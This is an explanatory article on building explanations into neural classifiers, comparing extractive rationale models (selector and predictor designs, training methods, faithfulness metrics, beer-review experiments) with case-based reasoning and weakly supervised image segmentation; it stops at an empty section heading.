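# Extractive rationales and case-based reasoning: two ways to build an explanation into a neural classifier

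## What it means for a classifier to carry its own explanation

Extractive rationales and case-based reasoning are two ways to design a neural network so that the explanation of a prediction is one of the steps that produce it. An extractive design predicts from a rationale, which is a part of the input that it picks out, such as a few phrases of a review or some pixels of a photograph. A case-based design compares the input with examples kept from training and predicts from the similarities.

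A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a beer review "positive" or "negative", or identify the species of a bird in a photograph. A neural classifier does this through many layers of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm runs the classifier on labelled examples and adjusts the layers' numerical settings, called weights, to reduce its errors. The output is usually one probability per class.

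Each layer between a neural network's input and output turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, or vector, which can be treated as a point in a latent space. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a network for handwritten digits that turns the 784 pixel values of an image into 40 numbers. Distances between points in a latent space are often more useful than distances between raw images. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels may change most of its pixel values, yet a trained network can place the old and new versions close together. However, nobody chose what the 40 numbers should stand for, and reading them doesn't tell a person why the network mistook a 4 for a 9.

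### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

Suppose a network labels a photograph "clay-colored sparrow" and a birdwatcher asks why. One option is to apply a second procedure to the network without changing it. The procedure might calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel (the gradient), blot out regions of the picture and record how the output changes, or fit a small, readable model to the network's answers. These methods all produce post-hoc explanations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) defines these as explanations produced after training, for a model designed without explanation in mind.

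A built-in explanation is a step in the model's own computation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists several names for this, including "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design". Under a test from *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the interpretable component must lie on the path to the output, so that changing it changes the output. A heat map printed beside a prediction fails this test because redrawing the map doesn't change the prediction. A rationale passes if it is the only input to the part of the model that makes the prediction.

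Even so, post-hoc analysis has long been the default. Madsen and colleagues think this is largely because companies habitually take a general-purpose model off the shelf and think about explanation later, and because few employ people who could build an interpretable one.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped make the digit network above, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that this default is a mistake wherever a decision can badly hurt someone, as in parole or medicine. By a black box she means a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

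Her first premise is that what people call an explanation of a black box is a second model, meant to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour. The second model cannot match the first everywhere, because then it could simply replace the first, and there would be no black box to explain. So the two disagree on some inputs, and the person reading the explanation does not know which ones. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a defendant cannot tell whether his own case is in that 10%.

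She then makes a point she considers more important, that two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that it mattered in COMPAS too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that never receives it. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, it remains unclear whether the score depends on race beyond those correlations.

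The argument also depends on accuracy, because the flaws of post-hoc explanation might be acceptable if interpretable models were much less accurate. Rudin denies that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. For images, where deep networks have an advantage, she reports that case-based networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. She also makes a more general and more speculative argument that finite data usually allow many different models with nearly the best accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes some that people can understand.

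*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter language model that can trace an output to words of the input, human-readable concepts and similar training text. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Across a thousandfold range of training compute, the penalty for the added structure stayed small and constant. These results count against the belief that interpretability becomes impractical as models grow, though a comparison with models of similar size doesn't show how much performance frontier models would lose under the same constraint.

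The first premise is the weak one. Some post-hoc explanations are imitations of the model, but a gradient is computed exactly from the model's own weights, so it cannot disagree with them as a second model can. However, a gradient gives the effect of a minute change, while the birdwatcher wants to know what would happen if the beak were missing. Blotting out the beak comes closer to answering that question, but it gives the network a picture unlike any in its training, and the network's reaction may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary birds. In the 2026 paper, Madsen and colleagues make both points and conclude that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle but that ordinary training does nothing to guarantee it. This claim is weaker than Rudin's "Explanations must be wrong" and seems better supported.

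### The step that stays opaque

The main objection to built-in explanation is that it usually covers one step of the computation and leaves another opaque. A small decision tree can be read from top to bottom, but Madsen and colleagues argued in 2024 that most neural designs constrain only part of the network and use ordinary black-box layers for the rest. Their example is attention, which computes a weighted sum over intermediate vectors, one for each word. The weights show exactly how much each vector counts. But an opaque network may already have mixed the words together by that stage, so the weights may not show how much each word counts, even though readers interpret them that way.

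Both approaches can leave part of the classifier unexplained. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) ask what is interpretable about an extractive model if the part that chooses the rationale is as opaque as the part that reads it. In case-based models, the network that produces the vectors is often a pre-trained black box, as *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Closeness in latent space also does not guarantee a likeness that a person would recognise, which is the main criticism in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021).

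Defenders of built-in explanation concede much of this. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish fully from partially interpretable models and generally prefer fully interpretable ones for tables of meaningful variables. For natural images, they recommend networks that use case-based reasoning or whose internal units correspond to separate concepts, because a model that used only a few pixels would not be useful. Similarly, the 2026 language model's makers promise answers to specified questions about an output but do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The remaining claim is about one step, and its value depends on what the opaque steps around it can do. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify, with the same tests that researchers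 apply to post-hoc methods.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, sufficiency, comprehensiveness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct predictions, even though the highlighted text played no part in any prediction. An explanation can therefore be useful and fairly plausible without being faithful at all, so neither users' approval nor their performance is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, and they call for measuring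 how faithful an explanation is instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful.

The distinction matters particularly for rationales because, according to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), work on them focuses on selections that people can read, while work on post-hoc methods more often focuses on mathematical measures of faithfulness.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness describe how much of the evidence an explanation contains. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, define both for a rationale. Write X for the whole input, R for the rationale, Rᶜ for everything left out and Y for the label. The rationale is sufficient if

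p(Y | R) = p(Y | X),

that is, if the selected part supports the same prediction as the whole. It is comprehensive if

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h,

where H is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about the label, and h is a constant margin. In words, someone who saw only the leftovers would be clearly less sure of the label than someone who saw only the rationale. A sparrow's beak could be sufficient without being comprehensive, if the streaks on its back would have identified the species just as well. The whole photograph is trivially sufficient, so the definition of a good rationale also has to include a limit on its size.

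These conditions concern the true distribution of labels, which nobody can observe directly. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets on which people had marked the supporting evidence, turned them into measurements on a model. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on input x, and r the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

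sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose a model gives a species 0.90 on the full photograph, 0.85 on the beak alone and 0.30 on the photograph with the beak removed. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85). A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, which is easy to misread. Both scores require running the model on an incomplete input, so the earlier worry about blotted-out beaks applies to them too.

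DeYoung and colleagues measured plausibility separately from faithfulness, as agreement with the evidence that people had marked, and the two kinds of measure ranked methods differently. On movie reviews, they took a single model and ranked its input words in different ways. Ranking by attention agreed better with the human marks than ranking by LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model around each prediction (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention. They did not compute faithfulness scores for models that pass only the selected words to the predictor, because they regarded those models as faithful by construction. Zheng and colleagues dispute whether that exemption is deserved.

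### Where the two styles come from

Li and colleagues contrasted extracting parts of an input with comparing cases in a short passage on related work. They listed four earlier works that built interpretability into a neural network. Two dealt with speech recognition, and the other two picked out parts of the input. In 2015, Pedro Pinheiro and Ronan Collobert trained a network that picks out the pixels likely to belong to an object. In 2016, Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola published a network that extracts part of its input as a rationale and predicts from it. Li and colleagues called both "extractive reasoning" and described their own method as case-based reasoning, an older idea in artificial intelligence in which a new case is decided by its similarity to past ones. They wrote that "it is possible for their ideas to be combined with ours", but did not say how.

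This division is still in use, but it no longer covers the whole field. The survey by Ji and colleagues places input selection in a wider family of methods that attribute a prediction to parts of the input, and treats prototype-based networks as a separate family. It also includes three more families, based on transparent functions, human concepts and logical rules.

Suppose an extractive classifier and a case-based classifier both correctly label a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow on a grass stem. The extractive classifier returns the label and the same photograph with everything but the beak blacked out. The case-based classifier returns the label, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow from its training set, and a similarity score, such as 0.87.

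An extractive rationale shows a birdwatcher that the evidence was in the beak, but not what about the beak mattered. Rudin makes this complaint about heat maps, using a picture of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Case-based reasoning shows which earlier bird counted and how much, but the birdwatcher can't tell from the score whether the likeness lies in the beak, the streaked back or the grass behind the bird.

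## Selecting words and predicting from them alone

Most extractive text classifiers follow the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which uses two neural networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some of its words, and a predictor predicts the label from those words alone. (The paper calls the selector the "generator" and the predictor the "encoder".) The training data give a label for each text but don't mark the evidence for it, so the selector has to learn which words to pick based on how well the predictor does with them.

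Their main example was beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where a reviewer writes one text and gives separate star ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. If the classifier predicts five stars for appearance, its rationale might be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

### The selector, the predictor and the cost

Each word enters the classifier as a vector, so a text x of l words is a sequence of l vectors. The selector attaches a number z_t to word t, which is 1 if it keeps the word and 0 if it drops it. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it goes through the words one at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, at each step. One half runs from left to right and the other from right to left, so the two hidden states at word t can together reflect the whole text. A last layer turns them into a probability:

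p(z_t = 1 | x) = σ(W[h_t ; h′_t] + b)

Here h_t and h′_t are the two hidden states, W and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Lei and colleagues tried two ways of drawing a selection from these probabilities. Independent selection makes a separate random draw for each word, so the probability of a whole selection is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. If three words have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the selector keeps the first two and drops the last with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. Each probability depends on the whole text, but no draw depends on the outcome of another, so the selector can't respond to keeping one phrase by dropping another that makes the same point. Recurrent selection adds another hidden state that records the choices so far, so the probability for word t also depends on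 z_1 to z_(t−1).

The predictor is another recurrent network. It reads the selected words and turns its final hidden state into a rating between 0 and 1. Training aims to lower the following cost, where y is the reviewer's rating and pred(z, x) is the predictor's output:

cost = ‖pred(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ|z_t − z_(t−1)|

The squared error is small when the selected words are enough for an accurate prediction. The term ‖z‖ counts the selected words, and the final sum counts the places where the text switches between kept and dropped words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalty on each count.

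With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02, selecting four adjacent words in the middle of a text gives a penalty of 0.08, made up of 4 × 0.01 for the words and 2 × 0.02 for the switches between selected and unselected words at the two ends of the phrase. Four scattered words also add 4 × 0.01, but each has a switch on either side, so the total is 0.04 + 8 × 0.02 = 0.20. The penalty therefore pushes the selector towards phrases.

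On the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ at twice λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.0003, selecting an isolated word adds 0.0015 to the penalty, and selecting a word that extends an existing phrase adds 0.0003. A network that read the full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087, so an isolated word has to reduce the error quite a lot to offset its penalty, while a word that extends a phrase can reduce it much less.

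The cost contains no term for comprehensiveness. If the predictor can infer the rating from one phrase, selecting more evidence only adds to the penalty. The cost also doesn't directly measure whether people can understand the selection, because Lei and colleagues assume that a short one is interpretable.

### Why training relies on samples

Training normally adjusts a network's weights by gradient, which means calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. This fails when each word must be either selected or left out. A tiny change in the selector's weights might raise a word's probability of selection from 0.60 to 0.61, but the selection stays the same, and so does the predictor's error.

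Lei and colleagues therefore minimise the expected cost, which is the average over all possible selections, weighted by their probabilities. This average does change smoothly with the selector's weights. However, a text of l words has 2^l possible selections, and for a review of average length (145 words) that is more than 10⁴³. To avoid adding them all up, they use the identity

∂E[cost]/∂θ = E[cost × ∂ log p(z | x)/∂θ]

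where θ stands for the selector's weights and E for the average over selections. Because the right-hand side is itself an average, a few random selections are enough to estimate it. Training draws some selections, runs the predictor on each, and makes each one less probable in proportion to its cost. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the cheap selections gain at the expense of the costly ones. The predictor learns in the ordinary way from the same samples.

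This technique, known as REINFORCE, gives noisy estimates. A selection of ten words receives a single loss value, so it is unclear which words helped. The predictor is also poor early in training, so a good selection may look no better than a bad one. In the beer experiments, most of the selected words came from the wrong sentences for the first few passes through the data, and then precision rose quickly.

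### The beer-review experiment

The collection holds about 1.58 million reviews. Lei and colleagues rescaled the star ratings to between 0 and 1 and used them as the only supervision. Ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, so a selector trained on smell ratings could do fairly well by picking praise for the taste. To weaken this correlation, they fitted a linear regression that predicts one aspect's rating from the others and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect. They excluded taste because its correlation with the overall rating remained above 50%.

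Lei and colleagues tested their selectors on 994 reviews in which Julian McAuley and colleagues had labelled each sentence with the aspects it describes. Precision is the percentage of selected words that lie in sentences about the target aspect. There were two baselines for comparison. The first selected the words with the highest weights in a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier over single words and word pairs. The second selected the words that received the most attention in a neural network with attention. All methods selected about 13% of the text for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

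| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Independent selection | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Recurrent selection | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

These are strong results for a selector trained without sentence labels. But precision only measures whether the selected words come from the right sentences, so selecting "and" from a sentence about the beer's colour counts as much as selecting "ruby". Precision also ignores what the selector missed, so selecting just one word from the right sentence of each review would score 100%. And since it compares the selection with people's labels, it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The figures also depend on the training data, which Lei and colleagues filtered because they expected the strong correlations in the full collection to confuse the model.

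The second experiment tested sufficiency more directly. It trained a network to find similar questions on the technical forum AskUbuntu, where a question has a short title and a long, rambling body. The measure was mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions are ranked nearer the top. The network scored 53.0 using the full body and 60.0 using the title. With recurrent selection, it scored 54.6 using about 12% of the words, slightly better than with the full body. Some of the selected fragments were error messages, which seldom appear in titles but are very useful for recognising when two questions describe the same problem.

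### Gates with gradients, and separate training

Much of the later work tries to make the selector easier to train. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the all-or-nothing choice with a gate, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the word's vector. For each word the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

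k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

It then stretches k to a slightly wider range, for example with t = −0.1 + 1.2k, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 closes the gate (0), u = 0.5 sets it to 0.575, and u = 0.9 opens it fully (1).

All the randomness is now in u, which does not depend on the network's weights. For a given u, calculus shows how a small change in a or b moves a partly open gate and affects the prediction, so REINFORCE is no longer necessary. The expected number of open gates also has an exact formula, so a researcher can set a target, such as 13% of the text, and let training adjust the penalty until the selector reaches it. When Bastings and colleagues tried setting a target with the sampled version, training became unstable, and sometimes the selector kept every word.

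On the beer reviews, their precision was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, at the same selection rates as before. On film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, their model reached 45.8% accuracy with around 40% of the words, compared with 42.2% for the sampled version and 47.4% for a model given every word. Some gates can stay partly open after training, which is a drawback because Bastings and colleagues count every word with a gate above 0 as selected. A plain list of selected words would therefore give equal prominence to a word with a gate of 1 and one with a gate of 0.3.

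*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) trains the selector and predictor separately. Its method, FRESH, starts with an ordinary classifier trained on full texts. A post-hoc method, such as gradients or attention, scores how important each word is to that classifier. A simple rule then keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed length. A new predictor learns from the extracted text alone. The importance scores need not be faithful to the original classifier, because it doesn't make the final prediction.

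Jain and colleagues compared this with joint training on five datasets, starting every method from the same pre-trained language model, BERT. The table shows F1, a score that combines precision and recall (1 is perfect), for the better of two selection rules in each case.

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
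| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The results of joint training also varied much more between runs. On the film-review sentences, its score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 when only the random seed changed, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Jain and colleagues had to impose the length limit afterwards on the models they trained with REINFORCE and with differentiable gates, because both tended to select either everything or nothing.

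Crowd workers also took the predictor's place, trying to label 100 examples from each of two tasks using only the extracted text. On full film reviews they were right 92% of the time with continuous FRESH passages and 99% with passages that people had marked. But they reached 84% with random passages of the same length, so much of their accuracy is due to how easy it is to tell a film review's verdict from a short excerpt. On reading comprehension, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH passages, 65% with random ones and 87% with human-marked ones. A trained predictor using FRESH passages came close to its full-text score on the same task, so text that is sufficient for a network may not be sufficient for a person.

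### Larger networks and recent results

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that a better language model can make a worse selector. On beer aroma, the basic two-network design agreed with human marks at an F1 of 41.8 (out of 100) with a small recurrent network but only 32.0 with BERT. They attribute this to BERT's transformer structure, in which each layer lets every word's vector take in information from all the others. After many layers, the vectors in a sentence become so alike that the selector struggles to separate the evidence from the rest. They measured the spread of word vectors within a sentence in several transformer models and found that it was much smaller in the final layer than in the others. In their own design, the early layers of the language model select the words and the later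 layers make the prediction. Its F1 was up to 17 points higher than that of earlier methods with pre-trained models.

The training objective has a different weakness. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) took the words that people had marked in beer reviews, replaced some of them with random words from the same review, and gave the mixture to a trained predictor. Once about 60% of the marked words were included, adding the rest barely improved the prediction, so the objective gives the selector little training signal for finding them. They instead train the selector on the length of the predictor's internal vector for the selected words. Text with features that the predictor has learned tends to produce a longer vector, and the length keeps growing as more of the marked words are included. The predictor still learns from the labels.

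With small recurrent networks and about 15% of the text selected, this raised F1 from 66.5 to 72.7 on beer appearance and from 65.8 to 68.7 on beer aroma. On hotel reviews, F1 rose from 46.8 to 48.6 for service and from 35.6 to 39.8 for cleanliness. In the cleanliness task, the basic design predicted the label correctly 97.2% of the time, but only 28.1% of the words it selected were ones that people had marked. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the reported precision and recall imply that people had marked only about 9% of the text, so a selector picking 15% could not have reached a precision much above 58%. Even so, 28.1% is low, and it shows that a predictor can succeed with words that people would not choose as evidence.

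Liu and colleagues also compared their method with Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters, and got similar results from both. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) found no large advantage for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on beer reviews. Llama 3.1 is far behind today's best models, so these comparisons are a poor guide to how well a current model would extract evidence.

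*Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, January 2026) addresses small networks, which suffer most from what Dai and Goebel call a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which parts of the input matter, and the predictor needs good selections to become competent. Their method, REKD, first trains a large selector and predictor as a teacher. A small student then learns from the labels and also learns to match the teacher's selection probabilities for each part of the input and its probabilities for each class. Each selection is strictly 0 or 1 when the student makes a prediction, but training calculates gradients as if it were a smooth quantity. A temperature setting controls how smooth, and training gradually lowers it so that the student moves from tentative selections to firm ones.

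Dai and Goebel tested this on film reviews and on images, which their networks divide into 196 square patches. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the models could use about 15% of the patches. The teacher's design reached 96.4% accuracy on average. With a teacher, a small network improved from 88.9% to 96.8%, and a tiny one from 79.7% to 93.6%. On film reviews, where the models could use 10% of the text, a teacher improved two small language models from 88.1% to 90.6% and from 86.3% to 89.2%. Both scored higher than when they read the full review without a teacher (88.9% and 87.7%). Limiting the input reduced accuracy more on a harder set of photographs in 20 classes, where the small network reached 84.5% with a teacher but 94.4% when it used the whole picture.

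Further tests on CIFAR-10 separated the effect of copying the teacher's selections from that of copying its class predictions. The small student network reached 96.7% when it copied only the selections, which was almost the full benefit of having a teacher. With only the predictions to copy, it reached 70.2%, worse than with no teacher. This supports the view that finding the evidence is harder than predicting from it.

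Dai and Goebel chose not to compare the selections with human marks. They argue that if a model trained on biased data diagnoses cancer from the name of a hospital, the hospital's name is a good rationale because it shows what the model relies on. This is a fair objection to using plausibility to measure faithfulness. Accuracy with a limited selection also has a weakness. A selector may pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of patches, whatever the patches contain, and Dai and Goebel acknowledge that designs of this type are vulnerable to this.

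Brinner and Zarrieß (2024), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use a single transformer to score words and classify the text, with no separate predictor. It reads the full text and outputs the class probabilities and a score from 0 to 1 for each word and each class. Training then makes two copies of the text, one with the low-scoring words faded out and the other with the high-scoring words faded out. The same transformer classifies both copies, and training adjusts the scores so that it recognises the correct class in the first copy but not in the second. This rewards comprehensiveness as well as sufficiency. The part that classifies learns only from complete texts, so it is never trained on poor selections.

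On full film reviews, the classifier's F1 was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary transformer and 0.930 for the two-network design. Its agreement with human marks was 0.544, compared with 0.508 for the two-network design. The gap in agreement was wider on scientific abstracts about invasive species (0.416 against 0.270), where one abstract can belong to several classes and separate scores for each class help. Removing the highest-scoring words from film reviews lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.851 on average, compared with 0.210 for the two-network design.

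In exchange, Brinner and Zarrieß no longer use the rationale to compute the prediction. Their classifier reads every word, and altering the word scores after training would not change the prediction. The scores are therefore closer to a heat map than to a built-in explanation, although they are trained to fit the model's behaviour.

### The exclusion guarantee

Selectors are difficult to train, and the reason to accept this difficulty is that the words they leave out are supposed to contribute nothing to the prediction. Liu and colleagues describe this as a guarantee and call it "certification of exclusion". The argument for it depends on three features of the design.

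An unselected word must contribute nothing to the prediction. Giving the word a weight of exactly 0 or deleting it from the text ensures this. A low attention weight doesn't, because many words with weights of 0.01 can together influence the prediction. In the design with differentiable gates, only words whose gates are fully closed are guaranteed to contribute nothing.

The selection must also happen before the network combines information from different words. In a transformer, the vector for "brown" soon contains information about the words around it. If the predictor received that vector from the selector's upper layers, dropping the neighbouring words would not remove the information they had already added to it. Dai and Goebel avoid this by setting the initial vectors of unselected words or patches to zero before the predictor's layers can combine them. Jain and colleagues give the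 predictor only the extracted text.

Finally, there must be no other route from the text to the predictor. For example, a connection that passes the selector's hidden state to the predictor would carry information from the whole text. The predictor may still have access to the positions of the selected words. In Dai and Goebel's networks, the predictor adds position information after the unselected parts are set to zero, so it can detect where the gaps are.

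Given these features, the predictor can use only the selected words. Let z be a fixed selection, and let x and x* be two texts that have the same words wherever z is 1. Multiplying each word's vector by its z gives the same result for both texts, so the predictor receives identical input and produces identical output, however complicated it is. It may still ignore some of the selected words.

The conclusion depends on holding z fixed, and in normal use nobody does. The selector computes z from the whole text. If g stands for the selector and f for the predictor, the classifier's output is

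f(x · g(x))

where the multiplication is word by word. An unselected word has no effect through the first x, but it can have one through g(x). The claim that such a word contributes nothing to the prediction is therefore too strong. What the design guarantees is that unselected words can affect the output only by affecting the selection. Jain and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their method cannot readily say why it selected a particular passage.

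Suppose a review mentions a "dark brown" beer with "thin foam" that smells of cardboard. The selector for appearance picks "dark brown", and the predictor gives a rating of 0.7. If someone changes "cardboard" to "coffee" but keeps the same selection, the rating will still be exactly 0.7. But if the selector runs again on the altered review, it may pick "thin foam" instead, and the rating may drop to 0.5, even though the predictor never received either "cardboard" or "coffee".

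## Finding the pixels that matter from image labels

Image classifiers can also learn to locate evidence that nobody has marked. Training photographs usually have a label such as "dog" but no outline of the dog, because drawing outlines by hand is slow. Weakly supervised segmentation trains a network on these labels and then uses it to assign a class to every pixel. The pixel-selecting network that Li and colleagues compared with rationale extraction is an example, from Pinheiro and Collobert's *From Image-level to Pixel-level Labeling with Convolutional Networks* (2014). Pinheiro and Collobert built it to outline objects rather than to explain classifications, but it computes its score for the whole image from scores for separate positions, so those scores are a step in the classification.

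### One label for many pixels

The problem is a case of multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to groups (called bags) and not to their members (called instances). A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. Here the photograph is the bag and its pixels are the instances. A photograph labelled "dog" has at least one dog pixel, but the label doesn't specify where. Learning is possible because every pixel in a photograph without a dog is known to be negative. Grass appears in many photographs without dogs, so a network that gives grass a high dog score will get those photographs wrong, while a high score for snouts causes no such errors.

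Pinheiro and Collobert started from the early layers of OverFeat, a network already trained to classify photographs, and kept their weights fixed. They added four layers that turn a 400 × 400 pixel crop into a 21 × 21 grid. Each position in the grid gets 21 scores, one for each of 20 kinds of object and one for background. They trained the added layers on about 700,000 photographs of these objects and 60,000 without any.

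The grid has 441 dog scores but the photograph has only one label, so an aggregation layer combines the scores for each class into a single image score. The softmax function turns the 21 image scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and training raises the probability of the correct label. At test time, Pinheiro and Collobert remove the aggregation layer and apply softmax at each position. They also shift the photograph slightly and run the network again, which fills in the positions between the grid points.

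### Average, maximum and log-sum-exp

The choice of aggregation determines which positions receive a training signal from the label. Suppose an image has four positions, with dog scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0. Averaging gives 1, and each position receives a quarter of the signal to raise its score, even if three of them show grass. Taking the maximum gives 4, and the first position receives the whole signal.

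Pinheiro and Collobert use a compromise called log-sum-exp. For n positions with scores s₁ to sₙ, the image score is

s = (1/r) log[(1/n) Σ exp(r sᵢ)]

where r is a setting that they fix at 5. A very small r gives almost the average, and a very large r almost the maximum. Differentiating the formula gives the share of the training signal that position i receives:

share = exp(r sᵢ) / Σ exp(r sⱼ)

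| Aggregation | Image score | Share of the position scoring 4 | Share of each other position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Log-sum-exp, r = 1 | 2.67 | 94.8% | 1.7% |
| Log-sum-exp, r = 5 | 3.72 | nearly 100% | about 0.0000002% |
| Maximum | 4 | 100% | 0% |

With these scores, log-sum-exp at r = 5 is nearly the same as the maximum. The difference matters early in training, when the scores are nearly equal and the highest one is probably highest by accident. If the scores are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the maximum still sends the whole gradient to the first position, while log-sum-exp at r = 5 sends it 35% and each of the others about 22%. Several positions can then improve together until the network has some basis for preferring one. When the photograph shows a cat, training lowers the dog scores in the same proportions, so it lowers the highest score most.

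Pinheiro and Collobert found that the network trained slowly and badly with the maximum. They tested it on the 2008 edition of Pascal VOC, a benchmark of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Averaged across classes, the network correctly labelled 44.3% of a class's pixels with the maximum, 47.5% with a plain sum (which also treats all positions equally) and 56.3% with log-sum-exp.

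### What the priors added

The usual measure of segmentation is intersection over union, which Pinheiro and Collobert call average precision. It divides the number of pixels that the predicted and true regions share by the number that lie in either. A prediction that covers a whole dog and an equal area of grass scores 50%. On the validation photographs of Pascal VOC 2012, the network's unaided predictions averaged 17.8%.

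Most of the improvement came from two kinds of correction at test time. The first, an image-level prior, multiplies each position's class probabilities by the probabilities for the whole image. If a patch of fur gets 0.5 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", but the whole image gets 0.05 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", the products are 0.025 and 0.36, and the patch is labelled "dog". The second, a smoothing prior, makes the labels of neighbouring pixels more consistent. The simplest version divides the photograph into small regions of similar colour and texture, called superpixels, and gives each region its most common label. The other two versions use separate programs that propose boxes or outlines likely to contain an object.

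| Corrections at test time | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8% |
| Image-level prior | 32.6% |
| Image-level prior and superpixels | 36.6% |
| Image-level prior and proposed boxes | 37.8% |
| Image-level prior and proposed outlines | 42.0% |

The image-level prior alone raised the score for background from 37.0% to 73.2%, so the raw network had been mislabeling much of the background as objects. Besides image labels, the best version relied on a program that proposes outlines, which had been trained on hand-drawn outlines without class names. This version scored 40.6% on the separate test photographs, compared with 51.6% for the best of three competitors trained with full outlines.

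In parallel work, Pathak, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) used the maximum alone. In *Fully Convolutional Multi-Class Multiple Instance Learning*, they computed the training error only at the highest-scoring position for each class present and for background. Without any smoothing, their network reached 25.7% on the 2012 test photographs, compared with 63.8% for the same kind of network trained on full outlines. They used a different base network and trained on Pascal VOC photographs, so the result doesn't contradict Pinheiro and Collobert's comparison. Without earlier training on image classification, their network soon labelled everything as background.

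### Why the map is not a rationale

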